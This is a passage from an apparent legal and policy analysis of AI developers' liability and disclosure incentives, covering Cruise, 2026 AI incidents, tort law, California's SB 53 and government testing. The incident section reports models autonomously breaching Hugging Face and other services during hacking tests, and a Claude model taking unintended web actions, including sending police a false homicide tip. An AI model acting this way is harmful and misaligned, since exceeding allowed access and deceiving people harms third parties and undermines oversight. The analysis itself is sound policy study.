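However, the defect does not easily explain why the trouble lasted so long. By early November 2023, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the collision. Yet in May 2024 it was only beginning to test again in Phoenix, with human drivers ready to take over, and the DMV was still reviewing the answers Cruise had sent in April. Some of this delay was Cruise's choice, and some came from wider doubts about its safety, but the company also had to convince officials to trust what it told them. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted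 wound" by leaders who did not understand how to deal with a regulator. Cruise accepted the law firm's conclusions and linked nine of the departures to its deficient response to the incident.

The closure of Cruise's robotaxi business should not be counted as a loss from withholding information. The scandal may have hastened it, but Cruise was already an expensive and risky investment. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis on 10 December 2024, more than a year after the crash, and Mathews (2024) noted that its executives had spent that year promising that the cars would return. The company cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million in revenue. Ford had given up its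 own self-driving venture two years earlier without any comparable scandal. General Motors' shares rose about 3% after the announcement, so investors seem to have welcomed the end of the spending.

Two differences make Cruise an imperfect guide for AI labs. Cruise withheld facts about an accident that had already happened, and the Quinn Emanuel report does not show that its leaders knew beforehand that the car would drag someone. Cruise also needed a permit to operate, whereas an American lab that misled CAISI would not automatically lose the right to sell its products. The export controls on Anthropic did interrupt sales, but that case did not begin with an accusation that the lab had hidden something.

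Cruise's failure also casts doubt on the idea that companies weigh these costs in advance. Its parent company had already forfeited $900 million for not disclosing a defect. Even so, Cruise's staff relied on a video that played badly instead of reporting what happened themselves, and more than 100 people had information that did not reach the person who submitted a legally required report. A large lab could make the same mistake with a test result, even if its leaders would have wanted to report it.

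### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is an example of a lab admitting responsibility early. Hugging Face reported a security incident in mid-July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had caused it during tests of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). In *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, Alspach (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

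The victim, Hugging Face, reacted mildly. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though he was amazed that the models had acted autonomously. Chris Cagnazzi of the technology company Presidio was more worried, calling the incident "extremely scary" because a leading lab had lost control of a model.

Küstür (2026), in *OpenAI modelleri dört hizmete daha sızdı*, reported at the end of July that OpenAI had acknowledged that the models also reached accounts at four other services. OpenAI had published its official report by 26 August. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency, but her article's summary includes the comment that "real trust in its people would be better". Openness seems to have protected OpenAI from an accusation of a cover-up, but not from doubts about its competence.

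Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI's admission does not show that a lab would report an incident nobody else had noticed. The admission is consistent with the cyberattack research, in which companies tend to disclose when outsiders already suspect something. If an investigator had traced the attack to OpenAI's models before the company admitted it, OpenAI would have had to explain why it stayed silent as well as how the breach happened.

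Anthropic's October disclosure is better evidence on this point, because the outsiders affected did not know they had a problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably makes some tests less realistic.

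In one case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic found it more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). That was less than three weeks after Anthropic found the tip, so most of the 81-day delay came from its failure to notice what the model had done.

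Although Anthropic had volunteered the information, the police publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) adds that police officials met company representatives. A lab that expects such criticism may monitor its models more closely, or it may decide that small incidents are not worth reporting.

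The known consequences of both incidents are therefore mostly embarrassment, extra work and some political attention. OpenAI also changed its policy on regulation after July, as described in a later section. It is harder to say how many customers or employees left over the incidents, because private companies do not have to publish such figures.

### What growth can and cannot tell us

The leading labs gained users and revenue over 2026 despite these incidents, which suggests that an AI company can survive a widely reported failure. Most customers were not among the victims, and a business that relies on a model for its daily work may keep using it even after it misbehaves in a test. A rival's model may not look any safer, since Anthropic confirmed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did.

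But growth is a poor measure of the loss. A company whose sales would have doubled without a scandal has still lost a great deal if they rise by only 70%. Demand for AI was growing so fast that the labs could have lost many customers and still grown. Both labs had also disclosed their part in the incidents, so their growth is little evidence of how customers would treat a lab that had hidden a known danger.

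An event study would normally estimate this loss from the change in share price, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price for most of the period. Investors value private companies when they raise money. These rounds may be months apart, and by then new models and contracts have also changed the price. Cruise's outside valuation had the same problem because it covered a whole quarter, so the fall to $11.80 reflected the injury, the job cuts and the slower expansion plans as well as the withholding. Google and Meta have public share prices, but AI incidents are one of many influences on them.

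None of these AI cases matches the one labs supposedly fear most, in which a lab finds a dangerous capability, releases the model without reporting the capability, and someone then uses it to cause serious harm. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had already published findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills in June. Claude's unintended actions also happened during evaluations and internal use. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada are closer because they are about whether OpenAI should have reported what it knew, but that knowledge was about one user, not a capability it had found in a model.

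## When is an AI developer liable for a danger it knew about?

Knowledge of a danger matters in American courts mainly because it makes harm foreseeable, and a company that can foresee harm has to take reasonable steps against it. Knowledge alone does not make the company liable for an injury. A maker of kitchen knives, for example, does not have to pay for a stabbing merely because it knew one could happen.

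Most of the relevant rules come from tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury. Judges developed much of it case by case, and it varies between states. In a 2024 RAND study, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that AI developers face considerable liability under existing law, especially if they neglect the safety practices of the industry's leaders. They also found much uncertainty about how courts would apply that law to AI.

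The lawsuits so far have mostly concerned chatbot users who harmed themselves or others, not the hacking and weapons skills that government bodies test for. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms, before 30 more were filed on a single day in September.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

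To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

Whether a lab owes a duty of care depends on what the plaintiff says the lab did wrong. A company generally owes this duty to people it puts at risk through its own actions, such as releasing a model. It generally has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

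The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand, who decided a case in 1947 about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

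Suppose a lab finds before launch that its model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital network. The lab estimates that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $2 billion in harm. A better filter would cut the chance to 0.4% and cost the lab $8 million, mostly through delay. The filter would prevent 0.6% of $2 billion, or $12 million of expected harm, so a lab that launches without it is negligent. If the filter cost $15 million, the lab could leave it out without being negligent.

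Suppose the lab had reasonably believed that both probabilities were a tenth as large. The filter would then have prevented only $1.2 million of expected harm, and the lab would have had no duty to use it. So the lab's discovery of the danger makes the launch negligent. But a lab can't protect itself by refusing to look, because courts also ask what a reasonable company would have found out. If a $500,000 test would have revealed the danger, failing to run it could also be negligent.

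The Hand formula counts everyone's losses, whereas under the decision rule drawn from Ball and Frazier's argument, a self-interested lab counts only its own. If courts applied the formula perfectly and always made negligent labs pay in full, the two calculations would lead to the same decision.

Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probability of an attack that has never happened. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil raised a deeper problem. Negligence cases tend to focus on whether the defendant failed to take a specific precaution. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a lab might take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. Weil would therefore treat developing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, where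 a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

### Defective products and missing warnings

Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability law. In California, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective by proving either that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test requires proof that the maker was careless, so the maker's knowledge matters less than in a negligence case.

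Knowledge matters more when a maker is accused of failing to warn people. Even under California's strict version of this claim, the maker is liable only for risks that it knew about or could have discovered with the best science of the time. In a federal case about a murder-suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg explained that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew of, according to the Daily Journal. These may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company that knew its chatbot could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts might not have known that the chatbot could encourage a killing. A lab that had measured its model's hacking skills would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the model could be used in a cyberattack.

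A warning only helps if someone can act on it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for failing to tell users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, and a parent who read such a warning might keep a child away from ChatGPT. But a public warning that a model can hack would attract criminals looking for a hacking tool. For a dangerous capability, it is most useful to warn the potential victims and those who can protect them, such as the software makers to whom Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview.

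*Raine v. OpenAI* combines these theories. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch its GPT-4o model before a Google product. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether the company "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The Raines also claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them.

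Proving that OpenAI cut its testing short would help the Raines show a breach, even if the company did not know exactly what the missing tests would have found. They would still have to prove that the breach caused their son's death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it, saying that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

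The allegations about testing are unproven. A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the suits in a petition for coordination, which lets one judge manage similar cases together. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes another bereaved father's suit as part of the coordinated proceeding.

### When a company pays extra for what it knew

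The compensation for an injury is the same whether the company hid the danger or disclosed it. Hiding the danger can make the company more likely to lose the case, but it increases what the company owes mainly through punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others.

To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Carelessness is not enough, but malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A lab that found a serious danger, understood it and released the model anyway might meet this standard, while one that misjudged an ambiguous test result probably would not. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so if the victims' losses came to $100 million, punitive damages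 would usually stay below $1 billion.

Punitive damages also depend on who in the company knew of the danger. A California employer owes them for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, approved the conduct or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. A warning that never left the safety team therefore creates less risk of punitive damages than one that the chief executive read and rejected. This gives companies a reason to keep warnings from executives, even though warnings are most useful when they reach the people who can stop a launch.

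### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Under the same rule, a dispute about who made a decision at OpenAI in June 2025 matters legally. That month the company banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after its automated systems flagged her conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after 10 February 2026, when she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

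The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar might seriously hurt someone and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. In the first federal suits, in April, the families also alleged that OpenAI stayed silent because a report would have exposed how many violent conversations took place on ChatGPT, which could have endangered a share listing that might value the company at nearly $1 trillion (Insurance Journal, 2026).

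The September suits added the allegation that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. If true, this would make punitive damages easier to win. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision and denied that public relations had influenced it.

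In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers had considered a referral to the police but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to The Logic, OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary later wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. Global News reported that OpenAI had already made its threshold for referrals more flexible "several months ago". These changes suggest that the old threshold was too high, but they don't prove negligence. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use precautions adopted after an injury to prove fault. Changes made before the shooting could be more damaging, because the plaintiffs could ask why nobody re-examined the accounts OpenAI had already banned.

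OpenAI has fought the cases on several grounds. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also said the province's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with little compensation, so the choice of court may determine how much OpenAI would have to pay if it lost.

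In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI responds that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

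A ruling for OpenAI on this point would not necessarily protect a lab that released a model it knew to be dangerous. The argument about psychotherapists concerns a failure to act against a user, whereas such a lab would have created the risk itself. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also complain about ChatGPT's own responses, which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called a central issue in the cases.

On 3 December, Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, except those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not given her specific, compelling reasons to keep the logs secret. Her order dealt with access to the records, not with whether OpenAI was negligent. But a lawsuit can damage a company's reputation long before a verdict by making public what its product told a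 user.

### What makes a catastrophe hard to sue over

If a criminal used an AI model to attack a power grid or make a weapon, the lab would blame the criminal. Courts sometimes accept this defence, especially when the crime was hard to foresee. They are less likely to accept it when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that same crime. A lab that knew its model could help attackers break into hospitals would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

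OpenAI has defended itself against a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be true of one user among hundreds of millions. The argument would be weaker if the lab's own researchers had identified the type of crime in advance, even if they could not have known who would commit it.

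Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In an early ruling on the question, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

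Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google never reached a verdict because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Other courts can follow the Florida ruling but do not have to, and the free speech question is still in dispute. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the same argument in the Florida State University case.

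The plaintiff must also prove that the model made a difference. If the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model, a free download or a textbook, the lab will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Much of the evidence is in the lab's files. The plaintiff can demand those files only if the case survives a motion to dismiss and reaches discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

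Even a victim who can prove all this may not be compensated if the loss is purely financial. In most negligence cases, US courts do not compensate strangers to the defendant for such losses, such as sales lost during a power cut. A cyberattack that closed thousands of businesses for a week without injuring anyone could therefore cost the economy billions and leave many victims with no claim.

### When silence breaks the law

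Tort law usually matters only after someone has been harmed, but some states have begun to require disclosure earlier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the law's duties would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

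Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

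A lab that found a catastrophic capability and left it out of these summaries would probably break the law, even if nobody came to harm. But SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, but hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. In Ball and Frazier's election example, a person uses the model to attack election systems, so the law might not apply. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, although they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

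The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nearly all categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals the model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as is known, did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it probably did not have to be reported unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

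*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It notes that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027.

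The fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million before passing the bill. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than a tenth of the $40 million that testing cost the lab in the earlier worked example.

SB 53 may do more by making concealment harder. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. In the cyberattack research, a company that cared only about its share price would hide an attack if the chance of discovery was below 20%. A protected whistleblower could raise the chance above that level. A breach of SB 53 might also help plaintiffs in court, since California judges can presume negligence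 when a company violates a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

### Losses larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a lab worth $300 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that would lower the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the lab can lose at most $300 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $300 million. A lab that considered only its finances would skip the precaution and save an expected $700 million. The chance that plaintiffs would lose in court makes the precaution worth even less to the lab.

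The limit hardly matters in a case about one death, because a large lab can afford the damages. It matters most for the disasters that governments worry about most, and the worst of those might leave no working courts in which to sue.

Weil proposes that labs pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused modest harm in an accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the lab had taken. This would give the lab a financial reason to prevent disasters whose damages it could never pay. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil would allow them without either. A jury would also have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that did not happen.

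Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have reason to inspect a lab's safety work and charge more for dangerous models. But insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks.

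These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, though those businesses may then press the labs to promise to cover their losses. A lab without insurance risks more of its own money, which should make it more careful about accidents whose damages it could pay. But it also has no insurer checking its work, and its victims have less money to claim from.

A share listing would give labs a different legal reason to disclose dangers. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its material risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. These suits compensate shareholders rather than the people a model injures. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that the prospect of a listing instead gave OpenAI a motive to stay silent.

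In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law could help families like the Raines. It would do less about a catastrophe, because even if victims could win more easily in court, a lab could pay them only from its own assets.

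## Does government testing lower a lab's legal risk or raise it?

A lab that lets CAISI test its model gets a record of the test but no immunity from lawsuits. The lab's lawyers could use the record to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff's lawyers could use it to show that the lab knew of a danger. In the earlier worked example, whether the record would help or hurt the lab could decide whether it agreed to the test. No court seems to have ruled on such a record yet, so the best guide is how courts have treated government reviews of other products.

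### What compliance is worth in court

American courts give more weight to breaking a safety rule than to following one. They often treat a violation of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to an article on Lawfare. If a company followed every rule, the plaintiff can still argue that a reasonable company would have done more, because most safety rules set only a minimum.

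The traditional rule in product liability law is much the same. As *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2024) describes it, jurors may hear that a product met government standards and give that fact some weight, but may still find the product defective. A few states exclude such evidence altogether. In December 2023, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2023) concluded that compliance evidence remained inadmissible in that state's product liability cases.

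According to Wittlin, evidence of compliance can help a defendant by showing that the company behaved reasonably, by serving as something like an expert's opinion that the product is safe enough, or by supporting a specific fact behind the agency's decision. An AI lab would probably benefit most from the third use. If CAISI had measured how far a model got in a simulated attack, the lab could cite the result against a plaintiff who exaggerated the model's abilities. The lab could not easily present the test as an expert opinion on safety, because CAISI does not declare models safe.

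### Three Supreme Court cases

A federal review can block a lawsuit entirely if Congress has barred the states from adding their own safety requirements. Lawyers call this federal preemption. The US Supreme Court has considered it several times in cases about products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed.

In 1996 a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. Riegel and his wife sued over its design, labelling and manufacture. They lost in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) because a 1976 law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a medical device that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The court held that a state's ordinary negligence and strict liability rules count as such requirements.

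The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review of devices. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighed the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the maker could not change anything that affected safety without the agency's permission. The court did not decide whether patients could still sue a company for breaking the federal requirements.

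Medtronic had been less successful in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), although the same 1976 law applied. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and her doctor blamed the lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead because it was "substantially equivalent" to older devices. Such a review took 20 hours on average, and the agency had emphasised that its decision did not endorse the lead's safety. The court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed. It later explained in *Riegel* that the shorter review was for equivalence, not safety, and set no requirements for the particular device.

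The clause that protected Medtronic covers devices but not drugs. Diana Levine, the musician who sued in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), lost her forearm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated this risk. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned about the drug entering an artery but not specifically about the riskier method of injection. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with the FDA's requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for an earlier settlement.

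The Supreme Court upheld the result, ruling that a drug's maker is responsible for the label at all times and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Wyeth had sent the agency new wording in 1988, after the FDA suggested changes. The FDA did not respond to that wording, and in 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the existing text on arterial injection. This exchange did not protect Wyeth from liability, because the trial court found that the agency had paid no more than passing attention to the method that injured Levine. The record also contained at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

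Judging by *Wyeth*, an AI lab can't rely on a customer's misuse of its model to end its liability. The jury held Wyeth responsible despite evidence that the clinician had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. A criminal's deliberate attack is a stronger excuse than a clinician's mistake, but the excuse is weaker if the lab had foreseen that kind of attack.

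### Where a CAISI test would fall

A voluntary CAISI test would probably protect a lab less than the 20-hour review in *Lohr*. Medtronic at least had to satisfy the FDA before it could sell its pacemaker lead. CAISI cannot block a model or set binding requirements for it, and no federal law substitutes its tests for state liability rules. Even if evaluators spent more than 1,200 hours on a model, they would have no authority to approve it.

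Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to give labs the protection Medtronic had in *Riegel*. A government announcement that lawsuits interfere with its testing would not be enough. The FDA tried something similar in 2006, when it declared in the introduction to a regulation that state failure-to-warn claims threatened its role. The court in *Wyeth* refused to defer to that statement, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without a reasoned explanation or any chance for public comment.

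Testing could still help a lab persuade a jury that it had taken care. The lab could show that it gave evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, fixed the flaws they found and warned potential victims. This evidence would matter most if the harm involved a danger the evaluators had examined. A CAISI test of hacking or weapons skills would be almost irrelevant to most current lawsuits, which are about suicides and shootings by chatbot users.

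### A law that trades review for protection

Congress has already offered makers of security products legal protection in return for a voluntary federal review. After the attacks of September 2001, these companies worried that victims would sue them if a product failed to stop an attack. Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 to keep the threat of lawsuits from deterring companies that could develop life-saving technology, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*.

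The SAFETY Act offers two levels of protection, designation and certification, which can greatly reduce a company's liability after a terrorist attack (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026, *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*). Designation limits that liability to the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires the company to carry. The department notes that a company can get this protection while a promising product is still in testing. Designation also sends any lawsuit to federal court and rules out punitive damages, according to Mondaq's *The SAFETY Act*.

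The U.S. Code (2023) requires a fuller review for certification. The company must carry out safety and hazard analyses and give them to the department, which decides whether the product will work as intended and is safe to use. If the department approves the product, courts presume that they should dismiss claims against the company. JD Supra's *Background on the SAFETY Act* explains that plaintiffs can defeat the presumption by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. A company could therefore lose its protection by hiding a hazard, but not by reporting one.

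This arrangement would suit Ball and Frazier's argument, but an AI lab could make little use of the existing law. It protects only products meant to fight terrorism, and only against claims that arise from a terrorist act. A filter that detects attempts to design a biological weapon might qualify, but a general-purpose model probably would not. The law also would not cover claims from an ordinary criminal gang's attack on a hospital.

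Extending the idea to AI would also bring back the problem of losses larger than the company can pay. The department cannot demand more insurance than companies can reasonably buy, and insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. A liability limit based on available insurance could therefore leave victims of a catastrophe with almost nothing.

### What a plaintiff could do with a test report

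In discovery, a plaintiff can demand any document that bears on the dispute, unless a legal privilege protects it or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to the case. Test results and staff emails about what to do with them would qualify. A lab cannot withhold a document just because it is embarrassing. If the document contains trade secrets, the lab can ask the judge for a protective order, which typically lets the plaintiff's lawyers read the document but limits how they can use it.

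Legal privilege protects a lab's confidential requests for legal advice and, in most cases, material it prepared for a lawsuit. It does not let a lab hide a test result by sending a copy to its lawyers. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm directed the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that it did not have to show Mandiant's report to customers who were suing. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. Labs test their models before every major launch, so they would find it even harder to argue that they ran the tests for a lawsuit.

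A lab that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government may also lose the right to withhold it from private plaintiffs. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question, including the one that covers California, have ruled this way. A cautious lab would therefore send CAISI its test data but not its lawyers' analysis of the data, so the evaluators would learn less about how the lab judged the risk.

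Public-records laws let federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from people who request documents. Illinois' new AI safety law also exempts some information from public requests, according to BillTrack50. These exemptions may keep a report from journalists and rivals, but someone suing the lab can demand the lab's own copy.

Classified results are harder to use in a civil case because the government can object. If it does, neither the lab nor a plaintiff may be able to prove how the lab did on the test. Wittlin thinks judges should ask whether jurors have enough information to decide how much weight to give evidence of compliance. A test whose methods and threshold are secret would give jurors little of that information, even if the government let the lab mention the test.

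The worst document for a lab would be a warning it ignored. Ford's Pinto case shows how test results can help a plaintiff win punitive damages in California. In 1972, a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a teenage passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and jurors heard that inexpensive changes would have made it safer. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which a California appeals court upheld in 1981.

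A warning from a government evaluator could be even harder to explain away than Ford's crash tests, because the lab could not dismiss it as one employee's opinion and it would probably reach an executive, whose knowledge matters most for punitive damages. If the lab launched the model unchanged and the predicted harm followed, its lawyers would need good evidence that someone had considered the warning and had a sound reason to disagree.

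However, a lab already has much of this evidence whether or not it lets the government test. For example, a plaintiff could ask for the results of OpenAI's own attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. A government test adds to the lab's legal risk mainly when evaluators find something the lab missed, or take a known danger more seriously than the lab did. Even then, the lab can reduce that risk by fixing the problem before launch.

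A lab that refuses testing may also find it hard to claim it didn't know what its model could do. *Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) lists evidence of what people knew at a given time as one of several uses for technical standards in court. If a public benchmark shows that most leading models can carry out a certain attack, a plaintiff can argue that any lab with a similar model should have expected its model to be capable of it too.

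### When it pays not to know

A company that fears a test result could decide not to run the test. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell modelled a company that first decides whether to pay for information about a risk, and then how much to spend on precautions. He assumed the company tries to minimise its own expected costs, including any damages, so whether it buys the information depends on what courts hold it responsible for.

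Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause $100 million of harm unless the lab adds a $30 million filter, which prevents all the harm. The lab can find out whether the model is dangerous by running a $2 million test.

Without the test, the expected harm is $20 million, so it isn't worth spending $30 million on the filter. With the test, the lab needs the filter only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so its expected cost is $2 million for the test plus a 20% chance of spending $30 million, or $8 million in total. Testing therefore saves society $12 million on average, but the lab's own costs depend on the court.

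| How the court decides | Lab's expected cost if it tests | Lab's expected cost if it does not test |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays for all harm, even if it was careful | $8 million | $20 million |
| The lab is negligent only if it failed to act on what it knew | $8 million | Nothing |
| The lab is also negligent if it should have tested | $8 million | $20 million |

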